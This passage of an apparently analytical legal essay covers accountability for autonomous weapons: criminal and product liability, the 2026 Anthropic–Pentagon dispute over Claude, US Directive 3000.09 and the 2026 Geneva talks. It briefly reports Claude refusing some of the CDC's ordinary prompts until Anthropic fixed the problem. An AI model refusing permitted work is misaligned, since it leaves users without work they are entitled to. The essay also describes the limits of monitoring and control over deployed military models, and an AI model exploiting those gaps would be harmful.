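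Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, would have judges adapt the law to avoid such results. They mainly discuss software that recommends targets to people, such as the Israeli military's Lavender and Gospel systems. They would treat AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators" and hold people liable for knowingly relying on them in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. They would also extend command responsibility to developers by treating the software as a "digital subordinate". Both ideas supply the missing perpetrator by treating a machine as though it could commit a crime. Coco rejects this under existing law because a machine cannot form a guilty mind. His objection is persuasive, because defendants should be able to tell from existing law whether their conduct is criminal. Legislators could create an offence of knowingly releasing a weapon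 with an undisclosed and dangerous fault. Prosecutors could then charge developers for their own conduct without having to identify another perpetrator.

### Guilt and control

In every version of the ambulance case, a court has to examine what each person did, what they knew and how their conduct led to the deaths. It cannot convict a careful tester or acquit a reckless manager because of how others in the weapons chain performed. Even when people commit a crime together, each must have contributed to it with a guilty mind. This supports Chengeta's view that responsibility cannot come from adding up everyone's contributions.

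A weapons rule need not define control as criminal law does. Criminal law sets a high threshold because it punishes people, and it usually intervenes after the harm. A weapons rule can require more, and earlier. For example, it could require developers to test whether their classifier recognises ambulances and to report the results, even though failing to do so would rarely be a war crime.

Bo wants meaningful human control to include the requirements of criminal responsibility, so that investigators can trace a crime back to the programmers who could have foreseen it. This would help a court, but it is awkward as a complete definition of control. Developers who could not have foreseen that their software would confuse ambulances with trucks did not control that risk and should not go to prison for it. But their inability to predict what the weapon will attack is a reason for an official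 to refuse to approve it.

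## Manufacturers: the Anthropic dispute with the Pentagon and liability for defective weapons

A manufacturer can refuse to supply a weapon whose developers cannot predict what it will attack, just as an official can refuse to approve it. In February 2026, the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, and the government tried to exclude the company from defence work. Claude is a general-purpose language model, but a weapon maker could use such a model to select targets. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a supplier may hold itself to a stricter standard than the law its customer must obey.

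### From contract talks to a blacklist

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

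That autumn the department asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

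Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying the department's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing either use, Fortune (2026) reports. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice reached the company on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had led the negotiations, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

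### Whose standard did each contract contain?

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely" when selecting and engaging targets. He did not reject them on principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he objected that frontier AI systems are not yet reliable enough to power them and that the necessary guardrails do not exist. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine.

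OpenAI, a rival company, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

The notation from the Australian system shows how far apart these terms are. Let L again be the lawful uses of force, and let A be attacks by fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission for everything in L. Anthropic offered

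L \ A

which means every lawful use except those in A. OpenAI's clause removes a different set, P, the attacks in which law or policy requires human control and the weapon operates without it. Attacks in P that break the law are already outside L. The clause therefore excludes only attacks that are lawful but contrary to department policy.

That is still a restriction, because it turns an internal policy into a promise to a supplier, but the department writes the policy. OpenAI said the contract refers to law and policy as they stood at signing, so relaxing them later would not loosen the terms. If so, OpenAI adopted the state's standard as of the signing date, whereas Anthropic set its own standard.

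OpenAI also relied on providing its models only through the cloud and keeping control of its own safety software. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This argument is convincing for a missile that has to work when the enemy jams its communications, but less so for a drone with a reliable link, which could send images to a distant server and receive a target in return. In an internal memo that a news site published, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor that had just won the business his company had lost.

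### The supplier's case and the government's

A supplier often knows things about its product that the buyer does not. In an email to Michael in January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the department about operations. The crew of the British Tornado might have survived if somebody who knew about the Patriot's classification errors had refused to field it until engineers corrected them. A company that sells a model for targeting while believing it will misidentify targets fails any plausible standard for a manufacturer.

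A refusal to sell also does not stop a government from acting. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another provider. Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from. In March, Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

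The government argues first from democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but none of them chose Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier added its own exceptions to the law, the rules for an operation would depend on whose software a unit used, and a commander might discover an exception in the middle of a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, complained that Lin had given too little weight to the operational uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

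Michael also alleged in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. Such a call could only have widened what the contract allowed, but it would have left the decision on whether an attack could go ahead to a company employee who lacked a commander's training, knowledge of the situation and legal responsibility. Amodei, however, said the restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

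DW reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, which Anthropic had refused to support. If so, the clause would have restricted little that the department planned to do at the time. The department can reply that its plans may change and that it should not need a supplier's permission to change them, to which Anthropic can respond that a change of plan does not make the model more reliable.

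Both arguments are good, but they apply to different kinds of restriction. A supplier is well placed to make claims about its product, such as that a model mistakes too many lorries for tanks. Whether a democracy should watch its citizens in a particular way, even if the law allows it, is a political judgement on which a supplier has no special authority, though it is free to decline the work. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons rested mostly on a claim about the product, and its restriction on surveillance mostly on a political judgement. The government's objection is weaker when it is to a claim about reliability, although it can reasonably demand to see the evidence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, and says the department did not accept.

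### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two procurement statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the August ruling made the block permanent. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read it as covering covert acts, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand.

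The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took the other side and in April refused to suspend the designation under the second statute. In its order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) reproduces, the court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses, whereas Lin had pointed to the company's public criticism. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

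The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department, while other federal agencies can still buy it. Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the petition was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take up the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

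Neither court decided whether Claude could safely select targets, but the Washington ruling still matters for any manufacturer that wants to build limits into a product. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A drone maker whose software blocks firing near hospitals also restricts what its customer can do. The government could answer that it would object only to limits that block something the contract allows, but a contract with an "any lawful use" clause allows a great deal.

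### What a manufacturer controls after delivery

The two courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude in ways that seem incompatible. The Washington majority wrote that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude" and might manipulate its design. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the military usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

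Much of the conflict disappears when the periods before and after delivery are considered separately. Anthropic trains a model before delivering it, and that training influences what the model will refuse to do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Once a model is running on military systems, however, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. A safeguard in Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores.

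The table compares Claude Gov with an ordinary online service and a munition such as the SMArt 155. The munition entries reflect how armed forces generally buy and store munitions.

| Form of control | Ordinary cloud service | Claude Gov on military systems | Finished munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | The company can replace the model. | The company can offer a new model, which the department tests and may reject. | The armed forces must agree to any modification. |
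| Access | The company can limit what a customer does. | None | None |
| Monitoring | Safeguards can detect harmful requests and sometimes block them. | The company sees neither prompts nor risk scores. | The company learns only what the armed forces report. |
| Withdrawal | The company can suspend the customer. | The company can decline to supply the next model. | The company can decline to supply more munitions or parts. |

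Claude Gov runs on cloud servers, but Anthropic's control over it is more like a manufacturer's control over a shell in a depot than a provider's control over an online service. If a unit had connected Claude to an armed drone, Anthropic could not have stopped it and might never have known. Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted a "veto" over operations is therefore hard to sustain for a model already in use.

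The government's concern about future models is more reasonable, because Anthropic could train the next one to refuse military tasks. But the department tests each new model in conditions like those in which it will be used, and in California the department offered no evidence that these tests would miss such a change. Tests can miss things, but that is true for every supplier of machine learning, including those that accept "any lawful use".

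A manufacturer therefore exercises nearly all of its control over a weapon before delivery, through design, testing, warnings and the decision to sell. After delivery, it can still discover defects and warn buyers. For example, if a later test shows that its software confuses ambulances with military trucks, the company can tell every army that bought the software, even if it can no longer change the code.

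### Suing the manufacturer

A contract protects the company and the state that signed it. The families of an ambulance crew killed by mistake are not parties to it and would have to bring a civil claim. They would not need to prove a guilty mind, as a prosecutor pursuing an individual programmer would.

American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, as when a factory fits one weapon with a faulty sensor. It has a design defect if the whole line is unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect if the maker fails to give adequate instructions about foreseeable risks. For design defects, many courts compare the product with a safer alternative. In simplified form, the design is defective if

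B < (p₀ − p₁) × H

where B is the cost of the alternative, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of harm without and with it, and H is the size of the harm. Suppose a second sensor would cost $3 million for the whole fleet and cut the chance of a fatal mistake from 10 to 4 per cent. If a court valued the harm at $100 million, the expected saving would be $6 million, and leaving the sensor out would be a defect.

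If the weapon uses machine learning, the family would have difficulty showing that a better alternative existed. Every classifier makes some errors, so one mistaken attack proves little. The family would need the test data, which the manufacturer and the armed forces hold and may keep secret.

Even a family with good evidence may lose because of the government contractor defence. The US Supreme Court set out its conditions in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), after a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if

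1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning is that when a government has deliberately balanced safety against military performance, juries should not revise that balance through lawsuits against its suppliers. The third condition keeps suppliers from benefiting by hiding dangers. Developers who hide the ambulance error would lose the defence and those who disclose it could keep it, whereas under the law on accomplices, concealment can protect them. But the condition covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a company that never tested its software on ambulances would have no known error to disclose.

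The first condition may be harder to meet for AI. Officials can approve a drawing of a hatch, but nobody writes a precise specification of how a neural network tells a truck from an ambulance. A court might accept an approved error rate in place of a specification, or might decide that the government had exercised no judgement about the feature that killed people. A general-purpose model that a company also sells to the public fits the defence less well than a helicopter built to order.

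A second obstacle is that the United States has not consented to be sued over its forces' combatant activities in wartime, and some courts extend that protection to contractors. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some of the victims sued the government and companies that had helped to build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of both sets of claims, so no jury considered whether the system should have displayed changes in altitude, the feature that one of its engineers had requested in the 1970s.

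### Human Rights Watch's argument

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic cited these obstacles as reasons to ban fully autonomous weapons. The military is largely immune from lawsuits, and its contractors often are too. Product liability law is largely untested on autonomous machines, and a defect would be hard to prove. Victims of war also tend to live far from the courts that could hear their cases and to lack the money to sue. A no-fault scheme could compensate them, but it would not assign blame or do much to deter careless design.

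The argument is strongest as a description of American law, on which its analysis of immunity mainly relies. *Koohi* supports it well because the victims were civilians, the official investigation found that the ship's crew had made serious errors, and the manufacturers still did not have to defend their design. The argument is weaker as a case for banning autonomous weapons in particular. The Vincennes's human crew decided to fire, and immunity still left the victims' families without a remedy. Legislators could instead narrow the immunity or make states pay, as Crootof proposes with war torts.

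The Anthropic dispute illustrates another gap in liability. Suppose the company had accepted "any lawful use" and repeated its warning that the model was unreliable, and the department had put the model in a weapon anyway. The warning would have helped to satisfy the third condition in *Boyle*. If the other two were also met, the company would be safe from liability, and the government would have its own immunity. The families of anyone killed would have no one to sue, even though the company and the department had both known of the danger. Civilians would be protected only if the company decided not to supply the model or the department decided not to deploy the weapon.

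### What a standard for manufacturers would add

Existing law imposes few direct duties on manufacturers, and the contractor defence rewards them for disclosing faults without requiring anyone to look for them. A separate standard could require manufacturers to test a weapon in the conditions it is sold for and to report error rates in a form that commanders can use. It could also extend the duty to warn for as long as the weapon is in service. Finally, it could forbid the sale of a weapon for uses that the tests do not support, even to a customer who has read the warning; of these duties, only this one would have prevented the outcome just described.

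It is also the one that a government would resist, because it seems to return the decision to the company. But if legislators write the standard and a public body checks the evidence, the manufacturer would be applying a rule made by elected people, much as an aircraft maker does when it seeks certification. A company would have to produce test results before refusing on grounds of reliability, and a defence ministry could no longer overrule those results by writing "any lawful use" into a contract.

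A legal standard would also bind competitors. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they remained fully in effect, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, while OpenAI took on the work almost immediately. Trade associations for government contractors told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members feared similar treatment. Few firms will report a weakness in their own product if a customer can treat the report as hostility, so a duty to warn needs to protect the firms that fulfil it. Lin's ruling provides some protection by treating Anthropic's public warnings as protected speech, but it does not require anyone to warn.

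Legislators would also have to decide which company the standard binds. Anthropic supplied its models to the department or to a main contractor, and it could not have tested a drone that another firm had yet to design. The firm that connects a language model to sensors and a warhead knows what the weapon is for and can test the combination, so it should have to show that the weapon recognises an ambulance. The model's developer can be given a narrower duty to disclose what it knows about the model's failures and to say if it has never tested the model for choosing targets.

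## States: the US directive on autonomous weapons and the 2026 Geneva talks

Governments have written few duties of this kind for companies, but they have done more to regulate their own armed forces. The United States has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, and in September 2026 the expert group in Geneva adopted a report that could become the basis for a treaty. Both texts list duties, but they differ in how clearly they identify who must fulfil them.

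### Who must do what under Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies within the US Department of Defense. The department made minor changes to it in 2017 and 2023, and Deveraux (2026) examines the revised directive in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College Press. Under the directive's central rule, the design of an autonomous weapon must leave the people who command and operate it able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The table sets out the main duties. The directive does not assign the design duty to a named person, so the first entry in the right-hand column is an inference.

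| Duty | Who has to fulfil it |
|---|---|
| Design the weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment | Developers, and the officials who write the requirements |
| Test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts | The department's testers |
| Approve it before formal development and again before fielding | Under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
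| Review whether it is lawful | The department's lawyers |
| Train operators and write procedures | The military departments, such as the Army |
| Use it with appropriate care and within the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement | Everyone who authorises, directs or operates it |

Good work on one duty does not excuse a failure on another, so in structure the directive is a set of separate standards.

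The directive is far more detailed about the years before a weapon enters service than about its use. For example, a weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. If the planner in Trabucco's scenario had meant to allow strikes only well away from houses, the drone's design broke this rule, whatever the operator did. The rule for the people who use the weapon is much shorter, and nearly everything in it already applied to them when they used rifles.

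Senior review makes it easiest to find who is accountable for a decision. If an approved weapon turns out to be unfit for its task, investigators know whose signatures to look for. They didn't know this in the case of the Patriot's known flaw. But the directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt, despite the shootdowns of 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal one.

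### Why the United States prefers "judgment" to "control"

The word "appropriate" has no fixed value. In the notation of separate standards, the commander's threshold is not a constant ti but a function

ti(w, m)

of the weapon w and the mission m. American officials defend this flexibility. A crew intercepting rockets has seconds to decide and a staff planning a strike on a bridge may have days, so a single level would be impossible for the crew or too lenient for the staff. That is a good reason to let the threshold vary, but the directive doesn't make clear who works it out. Senior reviewers can check that a design permits judgement. How much judgement a particular mission needs depends on facts that only the commander will have.

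The American working paper of August 2018 explained the preference for "judgment" over "control" with the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but approves its recommendations by reflex, and so exercises almost no judgment. A commander who studies an area for a week and then launches a missile that nobody can recall has exercised judgment, but has no control over the missile's last minute.

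Campaigners had used much the same example to argue that pressing a button whenever a light comes on is not *meaningful* control, so the two sides agree about the reflexive operator. They differ over the commander with the missile, because people can finish judging before launch, whereas control ordinarily includes being able to change what happens next. The directive calls for clear procedures to switch a weapon's functions on and off, but a duty of judgement does not by itself require that anyone be able to stop an attack once it has begun.

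In Geneva in 2025, American delegates objected to "human judgment and control" as a single standard. According to Reaching Critical Will, they argued that the term was new, that humanitarian law did not require it and that states understood it in different ways. The last objection is fair, but it also applies to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

### A proposal to define judgment across the whole engagement

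Deveraux, whose views are not official policy, argues that the directive explains how to get approval to develop an autonomous weapon but gives commanders little guidance on when they may use one. He blames a preoccupation with the last moments of a strike, and quotes Joseph Chapa, formerly the US Air Force's chief responsible AI ethics officer, who said that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". Deveraux argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He concludes that the department should define appropriate judgment for the engagement as a whole instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activation.

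Deveraux's framework has four "pillars", which are certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Planners and users of these weapons would need special training and a formal qualification, overseen by a single lead organisation such as the Army's artillery or aviation centre. Before a launch, the commander would have to complete a lawful planning process with a certified staff. Deveraux argues that completing this process satisfies the requirement of judgment, and he warns against reserving the decision for officers at unnecessarily high levels. The department might set general limits on the types of target and situation, but most restrictions would come from a checklist that planners work through for each mission. If a weapon attacked an unintended target, commanders would have to report and investigate it. The findings would go to everyone who develops the weapon, trains its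 users or employs it, perhaps through a database like the department's one for aviation accidents.

The weakest part of this proposal is its premise that people are always in control. Like the rule in Crootof's imaginary State Z, it sets a test that nobody can fail. The pillars are better because a commander who launches with an uncertified staff or skips the checklist has failed to meet them, even if the weapon hits the right target. The proposal therefore gives commanders the standard that the directive lacks.

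But the proposal gives the operator almost nothing to do after activation, and it treats a completed procedure as proof of judgement. As with NATO's targeting procedures, a staff can complete every step without learning of a flaw in the weapon. The database is the proposal's best remedy for this. If the Army had sent reports of the Patriot's test failures to everyone who trained or commanded a crew, somebody might have told the crews to doubt the computer.

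Deveraux also argues from precedent, citing three kinds of mission for which armed forces have long delegated part of the use of force to machines: hunting critical targets, stopping incoming missiles and denying terrain to an enemy, traditionally with mines. Mines do show that armed forces have relied on judgement exercised before the weapon acts, but they are an awkward precedent because they also kill farmers years after the fighting ends. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines for that reason.

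### What the Geneva group adopted

The Geneva group, led by the Dutch disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on its text for three years and held 30 days of formal meetings. On the last Friday, according to a United Nations transcript, he proposed to "stop the clock" and reconvene in the evening. The delegates finished early on Saturday, but the official date of adoption is Friday, 4 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the result as non-binding and reports that the United States had sought flexibility in the passages on human judgement.

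The report therefore places no new legal duty on states or individuals. Before states adopted it without a vote, Türkiye's delegate said that wherever the text uses "must", it reflects obligations that each state already has, and that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards". Other states may disagree with this reading, but they accepted a consensus that included Türkiye.

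#### Which weapons the text covers

Who has obligations depends first on which weapons the rules cover. Draft wording in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target. Under that wording, a drone, its camera and its targeting software make up one weapon even if three companies built them.

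Before adoption, in den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that the final version classifies a system by what it can do, not by the purpose it was designed for. A Patriot battery might therefore count even while its crew keeps it in semi-automatic mode, because it can fire without them. Developers' choices therefore matter more, since building in an automatic mode could bring a weapon within the rules however commanders use it.

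He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves chosen. The exception does not apply if they give the weapon only a category of target and it selects which objects in that category to attack. A programmer's target profile cannot replace their choice. The text would probably not cover a commander who sends a missile against an identified column of tanks, but it would cover one who tells the missile to look for tanks in a valley. Additional Protocol I already assigns precautions to those who plan or decide upon an attack, and the exception adds those who carry it out to the people who can choose the targets.

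#### Judgement and control

Paragraph 36 is the main clause on the human role. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered during the final session, lists what the draft then required:

- oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a human can assess whether the weapon's use is lawful and ethical
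- limits on matters such as the scale of an operation, the type of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements
- assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

A state would have to secure all four, but different people would have to carry them out. The commander would set most of the limits. Developers would have to prevent the software from changing its own mission and build in a way to switch it off. The list names only one actor, the chain of command. The requirement that "a human" can assess legality resembles the at-least-one standard because it does not specify which human, so a general at headquarters might satisfy it even if the operator knows nothing.

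The draft set a kind of minimum at the point of use, since someone would have to limit each operation in time and space. Its requirements for the operator were weaker. Even if a weapon has an off switch, nobody may be watching closely enough to use it.

The text still had much the same structure on the final evening. Türkiye recorded its view that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, and that the text does not require constant direct human control at every phase. A week later, in den Bosch presented the adopted report and said that it requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. This account comes from a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High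 Contracting Parties*.

Earlier drafts referred to human judgement and control, but by then the phrase was "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked the states to attach "human" to both nouns, presumably because control without the adjective could be control by software. According to a United Nations transcript, the Greek delegate also preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. If it does, the change matters little, though the new phrase would still make it easier for a state to count an automatic safety feature as control.

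#### The life cycle

The July draft required more of developers and testers than the version that states adopted. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), singling out the duty to test weapons in realistic and variable environments and the requirement that their functions be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It argued that such requirements are essential to meaningful human control. Commanders need measurements of a weapon's errors to set sensible limits on its use.

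According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version removed references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also dropped ethical considerations and narrowed the relevant law from international law in general to humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

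The American position seems odd given the American directive, which, as Deveraux quotes it, requires weapons to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". One explanation is that a government can revise or waive its own policy. It may be willing to demand explainable weapons from its contractors but not want other states to judge whether it got them.

The adopted report keeps measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and in den Bosch said that these depend on a further requirement, that it must be possible to understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects. As with the Delft condition, the person who must understand could be a designer with general knowledge or a commander who knows the place. If it is the commander, somebody has to test the weapon and explain the results, which again implies a duty on developers. Because the report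 no longer states that duty explicitly, each state will have to infer it for itself.

The same ambiguity affects the draft's prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The Red Cross proposed two additions that would depend less on anyone's foresight. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. An earlier draft contained this restriction, and the Red Cross illustrates its purpose with a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. A tank remains a military object all day, so the set of lawful uses, L(t) in the notation used for Australia's system of control, changes more slowly when the targets are tanks. Limits that a commander sets in advance are therefore likely to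 stay lawful for longer, though they could still become unlawful if civilians gathered nearby.

#### Accountability and the 2019 principles

The clauses on accountability have changed least since 2019, when the group completed a list of eleven guiding principles. Under those principles, people remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because they cannot transfer accountability to machines. The principles also require accountability for developing, deploying and using weapons, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control". Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) shows that a draft from March 2026 still had both ideas, and the campaign welcomed the one about not transferring accountability to machines.

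| Subject | 2019 guiding principles | Drafts of 2026 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Interaction between people and machines, in various forms and at various stages, should ensure lawful use | Human judgement and control through a chain of command, limits on each operation, human control of mission changes, and deactivation | "Control and human judgment", with measures on how people exercise them |
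| Life cycle | Assess and reduce risks in design, development, testing and deployment | Realistic testing; predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons | Measures at various stages; understandable use and effects; no references to design and development |
| Accountability | Stays with people, across the life cycle | Stays with people, within a chain of human command and control | Measures on responsibility and accountability |

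The 2019 principles can be read in almost any way because they let human-machine interaction take various forms at various stages. A government could rely on good programming, an attentive operator or both. The 2026 text is more specific about the human role, which is progress towards a minimum standard for the people who use the weapon. On design, however, the adopted version is in one respect vaguer than the principles, which at least mention it.

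None of these versions divides accountability among a developer, a tester and a commander, and even the term for the people who deploy or operate the weapon changed between drafts. An earlier summary by a chair of the group, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, would have had states ensure that "a human operator or commander" exercises judgement over the operational context. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in den Bosch's team replaced "user" with "operator", among other changes, in January 2026. A commander who deploys a weapon is one of its users but may not be its operator, so a rule addressed to operators could miss the person who decides the most.

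### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group had recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the group's text and decide on future work. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. The UN General Assembly had already asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". But such decisions need consensus, so the support of 70 parties is not enough to open negotiations.

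At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control and the group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria replied, in effect, that another round of discussion would solve nothing. Its delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine international law. Britain wanted a new mandate that preserved the consensus and stayed within the convention. China supported further work on rules and called for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

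Shortly before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The parties met from 16 to 20 November and gave the expert group two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". RTS also reported that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one.

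The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding treaty was "still open". Anews reports that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

Whether the instrument binds states is separate from how precisely it assigns duties. A voluntary text could require a named commander to set a time limit for every mission, while a treaty could require "human control" and leave everything else open. In practice the two are connected because governments tend to resist precise wording more when they expect it to bind them. Campaigners may have to choose between a binding protocol that repeats the vague September language and a voluntary document that spells out who does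 what. The voluntary document could be more useful to civilians near a target if armed forces followed it, but nobody could hold a state to it if they did not.

### A state answers for all its officials

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a foreign farmer on his tractor. His government does not have to find out whether a tester, a lawyer or a commander made the mistake before it brings a claim. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001 in its articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible when two elements are present:

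state responsibility = attribution + breach

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Anything an official does in that role is attributable to the state, even if the official exceeded orders. Additional Protocol I similarly makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. The expert group's 2022 report confirmed that states are responsible for their wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

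For other states, this removes the worry about dilution. Even if five officials blame one another, the state cannot claim that it was only a fifth responsible. This could also give the cumulative standard a basis in law. If the designer in the tractor case works in a government laboratory, a claimant could argue that the state had all the information it needed and failed to take a feasible precaution. That argument is harder to make if the designer works for a private company, because a company's knowledge and mistakes are not normally attributable to the state that buys its products.

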